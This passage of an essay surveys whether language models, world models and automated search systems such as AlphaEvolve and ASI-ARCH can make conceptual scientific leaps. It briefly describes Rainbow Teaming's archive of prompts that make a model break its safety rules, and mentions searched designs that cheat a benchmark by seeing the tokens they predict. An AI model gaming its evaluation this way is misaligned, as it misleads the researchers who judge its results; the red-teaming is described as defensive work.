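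Language models can do some kinds of abduction, such as inferring a disease from symptoms, as a doctor does. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy concedes this. His claim is about a harder kind, "manipulative abduction", in which a person imagines acting out a situation and arrives at an explanation that nobody has put into words. In Peirce's scheme, the person infers a new rule and not just a case.

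### Einstein's jump

Zahavy's one detailed example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein started on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no visible faults. One thing it relies on is that an object's inertial mass *m*ᵢ, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass *m*g, which gravity pulls on. The two then cancel:

$$m_i a = m_g g \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = g$$

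All objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum because their inertial and gravitational masses are equal. Newton confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand with pendulums, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to learn from.

Einstein started from the idea that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein took it as an axiom that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and by 1912 he had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks. Eddington measured the bending of starlight years after Einstein had finished the theory.

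Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He doubts that it could come up with those assumptions itself, because it handles the words of physics without any experience of falling or being pushed. He therefore puts his hopes in world models, which simulate physical events. He argues that a video generator isn't enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training videos. The world model must let an AI intervene, for instance by cutting a simulated lift's cable to see what happens.

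### Was there really no error to learn from?

The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury circles the Sun 415 times in a century, so the error is less than a ten-millionth of the total angle the planet travels. This error would have little effect on a training program that averaged it with millions of others. But astronomers compare an error with the precision of their instruments. If they can measure the shift to within 2 arcseconds, a discrepancy of 43 is far too large to be chance.

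Zahavy is right that this error didn't point towards curved spacetime. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. That was a sensible guess, because irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had led them to Neptune. People also try to patch an old theory first, so this failing isn't unique to machines. Djajadikerta recounts that physicists did the same with the ether, and that Michelson himself kept it.

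The anomaly later helped Einstein choose between frameworks, even if it didn't suggest one. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein gave up his 1913 draft theory in 1915 partly because it failed to explain Mercury's orbit. On 18 November that year, he showed that his revised equations gave the right orbit, a week before he presented their final form.

Einstein also had a clue that didn't come from measurements, because the theories he was working with contradicted each other. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy thinks an AI could plausibly spot this kind of contradiction, much as it finds a bug in a program, but he rightly points out that finding a bug is different from fixing it. However, he also classes modelling gravity on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism as deduction, which seems wrong. It doesn't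 follow from Maxwell's equations that gravity behaves similarly, so somebody has to guess that it does, and this guess looks a lot like the abduction that models supposedly lack.

It is also unclear how much a simulator would have helped. Newton's theory already implies that objects in an accelerating lift fall together, so a language model can work this out from a textbook. Einstein added the claim that the equivalence of gravity and acceleration holds for all of physics, including light, and a more vivid simulation of the lift doesn't supply that claim.

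*Position: LLMs can't jump*, in its version for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, still describes language models as "structurally incapable" of the jump. A single historical case can't support this claim, because it can show that one person made one discovery through physical imagination, but not that there is no other route. Zahavy also limits his proposal about world models to the physical sciences, and inventing self-attention didn't require imagining a physical experience such as falling. For inventions like the transformer, that leaves the broader claim that models are bad at proposing new premises. Some teams have started to test that claim with models trained only on old texts.

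### Good students and yes-men

In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames the way models are trained. He recalls being a straight-A student who could predict what examiners would ask, then discovering during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher. When he needed an idea that wasn't in a book, he could produce only minor variations on known theories. Wolf thinks companies are building models with the same weakness, because they test them on hard questions that already have answers and train them to be compliant assistants. On current trends, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers". He contrasts this with Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre despite everything he had been taught, which Wolf calls "his training dataset".

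Models have become very good at answering physics test questions. Researchers from Yale and elsewhere looked at 250 physics answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). On corrected tests, the best scores reached 94 percent. But *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and it lists AI examples of the first two but only a question mark for the third.

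Wolf's claim that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is now out of date. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with tools from number theory that, according to Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), nobody had thought to apply. One of Wolf's examples, CRISPR, also fits his argument poorly. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Very wide reading should make it easier to think of new uses like this for known mechanisms.

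The argument also runs together two pressures, one from prediction and one from later training. Fortune (2025) reports Wolf's view that discovery calls for the most interesting output, while models give the most likely one. But prediction doesn't train a model to know only the majority view. Suppose that 99 percent of the texts on some question say the Sun moves and 1 percent say the Earth does. If the model gives the first answer probability *p*, its average loss is

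$$-0.99\log p - 0.01\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.99. The best predictor therefore keeps the heresy at 1 percent, and in 100 independent answers it would appear at least once with a probability of 63 percent. So producing unpopular ideas is fairly easy. The hard part is telling Copernicus from the many people who were unpopular because they were wrong.

Jeannot takes nearly the opposite view to Wolf, arguing that AI systems have an advantage because they are free of the confirmation biases that lead whole communities to miss promising directions. This seems half right, since a model has no career that depends on an old theory, but it learned what counts as promising from the papers those communities wrote.

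### How much does reinforcement learning change?

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to do things that no human text demonstrates. In a common form of it, the training program maximises the reward but penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The ideal outcome is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where π₀(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, *R* is its reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that an unorthodox answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. With β = 0.1, the unorthodox answer ends up with a probability of 69 percent.

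This weakens Wolf's argument considerably if two conditions hold. First, the model has to produce the answer at least occasionally during training, or there is nothing to reward. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion will probably never come up. Second, the reward has to be high when the answer is good. A BLEU score could have shown that the transformer was good, but a test of fit to the known data could not have shown that special relativity was.

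If people rate a model's answers and prefer to hear that they are right, reinforcement learning makes the model more agreeable. When the reward comes from a program that checks whether code runs faster, it doesn't depend on whether the model agrees with anyone.

In his essay, Wolf calls AlphaGo's move 37 a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go. Like Hassabis, he thinks the test should be whether a system could invent Go. The strongest part of his argument therefore still holds. Reinforcement learning can free a model from imitating human answers, but somebody still has to choose the question and decide what to reward.

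### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy and Wolf argue mostly from history and personal experience, while Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. The team, from Harvard and MIT, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law.

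The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the planets' positions into sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

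The team then gave the model a little extra training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The test is based on the idea that how a learner extrapolates from a few examples shows what it has understood. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion, so its orbit alone is not enough to calculate the force on it. The researchers therefore supplied two true force values from each test system. Someone who knew Newton's law could work out the remaining forces from the distances, since doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

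The transformer's predictions did not follow this pattern. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another was sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). When the predictions came instead from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples.

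The first of the odd formulas can only vary between 0.54 and 1, whatever the mass, so it mostly indicates that the search found no real pattern, and the formulas shouldn't be read as laws the network had learned. But the result does show that nearly perfect prediction can come from a collection of shortcuts. A parallel experiment with the board game Othello suggests that this happens because a model learns only as much as prediction requires. When a model that predicted moves had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but its reconstruction still implied the right set of legal next moves.

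This may be only limited evidence about large language models, because the orbital transformer was tiny by their standards, saw only coordinates, and could not run experiments or write out a theory. The team also ran a small test on three general models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received five solar systems with 450 positions apiece, 10 of them with a number attached. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, and the formulas behind them were wrong, although simpler than the small transformer's. All three models had certainly seen Newton's law many times in training, but they failed to recognise that it applied here.

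In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha tried something closer to Kepler's own problem, giving ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated observations of the sky disguised as readings from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes the model had considered a description equivalent to planets moving in circles around the Sun, but it never reached ellipses. This was a single attempt, and Panchekha acknowledges that hiding the spherical geometry of the sky may have made the task too hard.

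Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the orbital study tested whether models have made the step from prediction to understanding so far, and that it left open whether they can make it.

### A transformer that does find the force

A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the failure came from the model's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated. Even after training, its internal map of space was too distorted to measure distances, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors.

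This produced accurate orbits, but still no gravity. The last change was to let the model see only the two most recent positions. In Newtonian physics, for a short time step Δ*t*, these are enough:

$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) + a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration *a*, which comes from gravity, bends the path. The researchers then checked how well they could read two kinds of quantity from the network's internal numbers, where a score of 1 is perfect.

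| Positions the model sees | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history of positions, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, but with a short history it had to compute the force, as Newton would. The long-history model predicted orbits better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who selected models by prediction error would therefore have discarded the one that computed the force.

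The follow-up weakens the idea that transformers can't represent a physical law, but it doesn't show that one discovered gravity. Every star in its main dataset had the same mass. If the masses had varied, as they did in the original study, the network would have needed at least three positions instead of two to measure the unknown acceleration. The test was also easier because, as Vafa and colleagues had warned, a quantity can be readable inside a network without guiding what the network does on new tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they knew which quantity to look for, and the network never produced an equation.

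### Is discovery a kind of compression?

The orbital experiments bear on an older theory of scientific discovery. In 2008 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that scientists are driven by progress in compression. In his account, they look for a short program that reproduces their observations, and they feel the joy of discovery when they find a shorter one. Zahavy calls this the prevailing view in machine learning and argues against it in much of his paper.

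A standard way to make the idea precise is to add two lengths, both in bits:

$$\text{total length} = L(\text{theory}) + L(\text{data given the theory})$$

The second term is the number of bits needed to record whatever the theory fails to predict. Training a language model already reduces a similar quantity, because the loss for a token, measured with base-2 logarithms, is the number of bits needed to record that token. A token that the model gives a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits to record.

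The orbital study doesn't refute Schmidhuber, even though the transformer compressed the orbits very well without finding the law. Ordinary training doesn't penalize the first term, the length of the theory itself. The transformer's "theory" was 109 million numbers, whereas Newton's fits on one line, so a compressor that had to minimize both terms would have been pushed strongly toward Newton's.

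General relativity is a harder case. Here is a comparison with invented lengths, in which each later discovery, such as the bending of starlight, costs the Newtonian theories another 100 bits:

| | Newton | Newton plus Vulcan | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,300 |
| Unexplained data in 1907 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total in 1907 | 1,100 | 1,060 | 1,300 |
| Total after three more discoveries | 1,400 | 1,360 | 1,300 |

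Zahavy objects that in 1907, compression would have favored adding an imaginary planet to Newton's theory to explain Mercury's orbit. A defender of Schmidhuber can answer that theories contain redundancy too. Newton's theory has to assume that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, while general relativity explains why they are, and removing an assumption shortens the theory even when no prediction is wrong. Zahavy replies that this simplicity became visible only at the end. Einstein's equations got longer and messier along the way, so a compressor that accepted only changes that immediately shorten the description would have rejected the intermediate steps.

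Zahavy seems right about the search, and Schmidhuber about the standard. Compression is a good way to compare finished theories but a poor guide halfway to one. It already works where the intermediate steps are short. Anthropic (2026), in a roundup of research, describes how a model found a simple formula hidden behind long expressions in particle physics, on a problem that people had chosen. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the orbital study's authors, wants evaluators to score AI systems on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on predictive accuracy, according to Zhang (2026), in *Can AI achieve "Einstein-style" scientific breakthroughs?*. (Zhang dates the orbital experiment to July 2026, but the paper is from July 2025.)

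### Which limits would apply to any language model?

Most of these obstacles come from present methods. Developers can reward a model for well-founded disagreement and change how it represents space or how much history it sees. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the recent shift in AI for physics, from finding equations to making black-box predictions, to human incentives and practical choices. If physical experience matters as much as Zahavy thinks, lacking it is a bigger problem for a model that only reads and writes text than for a research agent that can run a simulator or a laboratory.

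A language model can also, in principle, write any text, because the softmax function gives every possible token a probability above zero. That includes Einstein's two principles of special relativity, which consist of ordinary words. They might be extremely improbable for a model trained only on nineteenth-century physics, but further training or a guided search can change that probability.

When two theories fit the data equally well, the data can't determine which is better. This limit applies to every learner, including language models. Vafa and colleagues based their test on a related result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats another on average if the world could follow any pattern. A learner therefore needs some preference among theories that doesn't come from the data at hand. Einstein, for example, was convinced that the laws of physics shouldn't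 favor any particular state of motion. A language model's preferences come from its design, its reward and the people who wrote its training texts. In the orbital follow-up, the preference that led to Newton's law was the restriction to two positions, which the researchers chose because they already knew the law.

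## Can machine search reach ideas outside its starting framework?

The restriction to two positions in the orbital follow-up is typical of automated search. Before the machine starts, people usually decide what counts as a candidate, how to score it and which candidates to keep. A bad choice on any of these can leave the search stuck at a local optimum, so researchers have tried to automate parts of all three.

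### From a menu of parts to whole programs

Researchers have used automated methods, called architecture search, to design neural networks since at least 2016. They usually gave the search a list of operations to choose from. If a network has 10 layers and each layer can use one of five operations, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible designs. That is far more than a person could test, but none of them contains self-attention unless somebody put it on the list. Architecture search before 2025 therefore mostly produced new arrangements of building blocks that people had supplied.

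In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and the search space around it, and a conventional algorithm then searches that space. In Wiggins's terms, the model writes the rules *R*. It presumably bases them on training data about networks that people built, so the space may still be a familiar one.

Searching over programs widens the space much more, since a program can express any calculation. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. The user supplies a scoring function and a starting program and marks the parts of the program that may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

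1. It picks a program from its database to improve, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes an edit.
3. It applies the edit and runs the new program through the scoring function, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
4. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

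Its most famous result concerns matrix multiplication. A large class of methods for multiplying two matrices fits this form:

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_i u_{ri}\,a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{rj}\,b_j\Big), \qquad c_k = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_{rk}\,m_r$$

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the entries of the two matrices and of their product. The task is to find coefficients *u*, *v* and *w* that always give the right answer with as few multiplications *R* as possible. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. That is only 2 percent fewer, but the reduction compounds for larger matrices because the entries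 can themselves be matrices. Multiplying 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five rounds of the method, which reduces the number of multiplications by about 10 percent.

AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for the coefficients by gradient descent, and improved that program over 15 edits. Some of the edits added random noise and a penalty that pushes coefficients towards whole and half numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the resulting optimization procedure novel, which seems fair. But the equations above, which turn the invention of an algorithm into a search for numbers, go back to Strassen's work. People also chose the score, wrote the starting program, and told the language model to favour near-whole numbers. Even choosing the goal can take a lot of work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints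 and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

### How much does the search itself contribute?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared the gains from a better search method with those from a better search space. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to find the lowest possible bound in an inequality from Fourier analysis, and AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize. Every method they tried then reached 0.3482 on a budget of $20, including one that asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The rewriting, which was done by people, led to an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the one AlphaEvolve had found by searching the old version.

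Search still mattered on some problems. For example, in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fit 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it, while the simple methods reached only 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from its search procedure.

Even in a space that contains every program, a search may spend most of its time near its starting program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were less common but had about 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

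The team also took programs from partway through the runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 trials for each program. On the mathematical problems, tuning matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases. Much of the later evolution was therefore tuning that a method needing less compute could have done. But the runs lasted only 100 steps, and longer runs with stronger models might restructure programs more often.

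### A learning rule that a machine found

A search can also look for the rule by which other programs learn. People worked out such rules by hand for decades, including the one from 1992 that AlphaGo used in self-play. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, had a machine find one. In outline, each agent in a large population plays games and changes its weights θ according to a shared rule:

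$$\Delta\theta = f_\eta(\text{experience})$$

The rule has its own parameters, η, which an outer training process adjusts so that agents learning with the rule earn more reward.

The discovered rule beat all existing rules on Atari, a standard set of old video games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score as 13.86, on a scale where a human player scores about 1. The rule also worked on games not used to discover it, such as NetHack. A second version, discovered using a more varied set of games, performed even better.

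This result goes further beyond its starting point than most architecture search does. The agents make predictions as they play, and the researchers did not specify what some of these predictions should mean. The rule used them, and some turned out to anticipate large rewards or how undecided the agent would soon be. Five years earlier, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function, which estimates future reward. The new predictions show that it can, at least in part.

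But people still chose the games, the reward and the outer training process. They also decided that an agent should consist of a policy and some predictions, and that the rule should update both. The result is therefore a new method within reinforcement learning. Other researchers can use the rule, but it is unusually opaque, so they can't easily find an idea in it to build on, as they did with attention.

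### Why the right step can look useless

All these searches favour candidates that score well, which is a problem when a better idea can only be reached through candidates that score badly. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that this is normal, because a major invention depends on earlier inventions, or stepping stones, that people made for other purposes. Judged by the final goal, a stepping stone looks no better than countless useless things, so a search that selects by that goal will probably discard it. In Raileanu's example, as recounted by Air Street Press, someone in the 1800s who wanted a computer would have tried to improve the abacus rather than develop the vacuum tube, because an amplifier is no help with arithmetic.

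The claim that an invention's prerequisites come from people pursuing other goals doesn't always hold. At least one of the transformer's prerequisites, attention, came from earlier work by people who were also trying to improve translation. Residual connections, another prerequisite, fit the claim better. The examples supporting the claim were also chosen in hindsight. The vacuum tube led to later inventions, but many other devices led nowhere. Even if the final goal can't be used to identify the intermediate inventions it requires, that doesn't show that any other criterion can.

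The simplest way for a search to get through bad scores is to accept some of them at random. Mabrok lists this technique, called simulated annealing, among possible remedies for science itself. The search accepts a drop of size Δ with probability

$$p = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where *T*, the "temperature", sets its tolerance for bad steps. Take the climber stuck at a score of 10 in a row of positions that score 4, 7, 10, 6, 1, 5, 14 and 30. To reach the 30 it has to accept a drop of 4 and then one of 5. With *T* = 2, the probabilities are 14 and 8 percent, so it accepts both in about 1 percent of attempts. If the drops were five times as large, it would do so about once in 6 billion attempts. Raising the temperature helps, but a very tolerant search wanders at random.

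### Rewarding difference

Lehman and Stanley's own remedy, novelty search, ignores the score while it searches. It rewards a candidate *x* for being unlike what the search has already found:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the *k* most similar earlier candidates, and *d* measures how different two candidates are. In the row of positions, let *k* = 1 and let *d* be the number of steps between two positions. A novelty search that starts at the left end reaches the score of 10 after two moves, as the climber does. The position behind it has a novelty of 0 because the search has already been there, and the next position has a novelty of 1. The search therefore moves on, even though the score falls to 6 and then to 1, and reaches the position that scores 30 five moves after the 10.

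Searching for novelty succeeds here partly because there are only eight positions to visit. If candidates differed in ten features with ten possible values each, there would be 10 billion combinations, and novelty gives no reason to try the useful ones first. Practical versions therefore compare candidates by what they do instead of by their internal structure. Two programs that steer a robot into the same corner of a maze count as the same, even if their code is very different. This makes the search space much smaller, but somebody has to decide which behaviour matters.

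Every novel candidate also costs something to test. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as the cost of generating hypotheses approaches zero, the bottleneck becomes the money and equipment needed to test them. Novelty search is practical when a test is a program that runs for a few seconds, but impractical when it is a clinical trial. One estimate they cite puts the cost of bringing a new drug to market at $2.6 billion.

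Quality-diversity methods combine the two kinds of reward. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides candidates into categories and keeps the highest scorer in each, even if it is far worse than the best candidate overall. For example, a search for translation programs in 2016 could have kept the best program with recurrence and the best without. The table uses invented scores to compare this search with one that keeps only the best program overall.

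| After test | Best-only search | Archive: recurrent | Archive: not recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | none |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
| 3 | 26 | 25 | 28 |

In the first test, both searches remove recurrence, and the resulting program scores 18. The best-only search discards that program and uses its other two tests on the recurrent one, which has little room left to improve. The archive search keeps the program that scored 18 because no other program is in its category, and two improvements raise its score to 28.

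This works only because somebody thought of recurrence as a category. An archive preserves only the kinds of difference that its designers thought to measure. AlphaEvolve's database uses a method inspired by MAP-Elites, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of what such methods measure. If the archive in the table had sorted programs by length, the one that scored 18 could easily have shared a category with a better recurrent program and been discarded.

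### Raileanu's proposal

Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2026 to combine three of these approaches. Reinforcement learning would find better solutions wherever a reward can measure progress. Divergent search, which includes novelty search and quality-diversity methods, would look for new problems and keep ideas even if they are not useful yet. The system would also practise on many research tasks to get better at discovery in general.

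Her group had already used an archive in AI safety. Air Street Press describes how Rainbow Teaming collected prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, sorted them into a grid by type of risk and type of attack, and adapted what worked in one category for use in another. Training on these prompts made it harder to get the model to break those rules. But people knew in advance which risks and attacks to put on the grid, and nobody has such a grid for research ideas.

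Reinforcement learning and search over research code have produced less original work so far. Raileanu's team built MLGym, a set of 13 machine-learning tasks for research agents. Agents improved on the starting programs, but by tuning settings and swapping in known architectures. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (2026), Goldie, Wang, Raileanu and colleagues suspect that the set-up was partly responsible, since an agent that starts with a complete working program may be less inclined to try something different.

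Goldie and colleagues therefore built DiscoGen, which generates research tasks automatically, and DiscoBench, a small fixed set of those tasks for testing agents. A task might ask an agent to write a loss function and a network for a game-playing program, starting from empty files. The agent develops them on two games, and the benchmark scores them on two others that the agent has never seen. The number of possible tasks in one area of machine learning is

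$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The 6 comes from three ways of measuring success and two kinds of starting code, and *b* is the number of software variants. Each of the *m* parts of the program is either open to change or fixed, and each of the *d* datasets is for development, for testing or unused. With one variant, six parts and ten datasets, there are already more than 21 million tasks. (Air Street Press gives a total of more than 400 million, while the paper puts it at around 100 billion.)

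Practice on varied tasks seems to help. When Goldie and colleagues tuned an agent's instructions on more tasks, the agent did better on new ones, including tasks from areas of machine learning it had not practised on. The discovered reinforcement learning rule also improved with more varied games. But most of DiscoGen's 21 million tasks combine the same few ingredients. DiscoGen also overwrites any change to the fixed parts before it scores the result, which prevents cheating but rules out any idea that requires changing those parts.

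Another way to improve discovery is to let a research agent rewrite its own code. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one such system, AIDE², for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised its average score on a set of AI research tasks from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. The accepted changes included a new policy for choosing which solution to work on next, and the improved agent also sped up progress on an unfamiliar problem, weather forecasting. However, the system searched for rewrites by hill climbing, and it could not change its rule for accepting them or the tasks used to score them.

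Raileanu acknowledges a gap in the proposal when she asks, "do you have the right signal?" All three approaches need some signal of what is worth keeping, and nobody has a good one for novelty or taste. As a stopgap, she suggests that a language model could judge which ideas a person would find interesting. The model can probably filter out repetition and obvious nonsense, but it learned its standards from existing work, and Kuhn argued that a scientific revolution can change those standards.

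### The "AlphaGo moment" for architecture discovery

The 2025 system ASI-ARCH used a judge of this kind to search for new neural networks. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first appeared as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", and its original summary compared the results to move 37.

The researchers searched for improvements to DeltaNet, a network that uses linear attention, which requires computation proportional to the length of a text rather than to the square of the length. In each round, a language model read about earlier experiments and consulted a library drawn from about 100 research papers. It then proposed a design, without being limited to a fixed set of components, and wrote the code. The system trained the network and analysed the result.

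ASI-ARCH tested 1,773 designs as tiny networks with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of them passed its filters by beating DeltaNet. The team tried about 150 of these at 340 million weights, counted 105 as state of the art, and then trained the best five at 1.3 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
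| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Weakest of the five | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times the lead of Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Both leads are small, and sceptics soon suggested that the winners might owe their scores to chance. The table gives this some support. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scores 0.58 points lower here, mostly because it drops almost 7 points on a single benchmark. If one benchmark can move the average that much, a one-point lead for the best of five finalists isn't very secure. The five designs also gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.29 on the new ones.

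The new designs also processed 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in training and used 42 to 99 percent more memory. A fairer comparison might give DeltaNet the same amount of compute, which would probably reduce the new designs' lead.

There is better evidence that the search found something general. ASI-ARCH turned its results into design rules and applied them to three other kinds of network. One gained 2.05 points, but the other two gained only 0.35 and 0.14.

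The original paper also claimed a "scaling law" for discovery, because the number of state-of-the-art designs rose steadily with the number of experiments. But that count doesn't measure how much the designs improved, since it would keep rising even if each new design were only as good as the last.

The designs mostly recombined existing ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where each idea came from. Among the 105 best designs, it traced 48.6 percent of the ideas to the library of papers and 44.8 percent to the system's earlier experiments, and classed only 6.6 percent as original. Across all designs, it classed 10.1 percent as original, so the best ones were, if anything, less original. They relied mainly on well-known parts such as gates, which control how much of a signal passes through. These labels are rough, and the transformer would probably have scored low on originality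 too. But the transformer dropped the central part of existing systems, whereas the best ASI-ARCH designs kept DeltaNet's approach and added paths around it.

The scoring made a larger departure unlikely. One third of a design's score came from a language model that rated its novelty, elegance and efficiency from 1 to 10. The team set DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, so no design could earn more from the judge than an existing human one. The other two thirds came from loss and benchmark results, and the formula gave less and less credit for large gains. If a design's loss was more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, the system discarded it as probably cheating, for instance by looking at the tokens it was supposed to predict. This rule would also have discarded a real breakthrough, though it is a sensible precaution because such a result nearly always means a bug.

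In a later project, agents both rearranged known parts and wrote new ones. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to combine basic components, including those of the transformer and Mamba. At a billion weights, the best designs were 2.4 and 3.8 percent more accurate than the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2. When 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms for long texts, their best designs came within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of the best human results on two tasks but did not beat them.

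## Have AI agents invented new machine-learning methods?

Pepe and colleagues had agents design attention mechanisms, so the part of the network to work on was set in advance. A harder test gives an agent a general goal, such as training a model better or faster, and lets it choose the idea. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, mostly by comparing agents with people who had worked on the same problem. The agents made anywhere from almost none to more than 80 percent of the progress that people had made. The range is wide partly because the tests measured different things.

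### Matching a method the agents had not seen

The most direct test is InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test as taking a recent human invention that a model has never seen and asking the model for something equally good.

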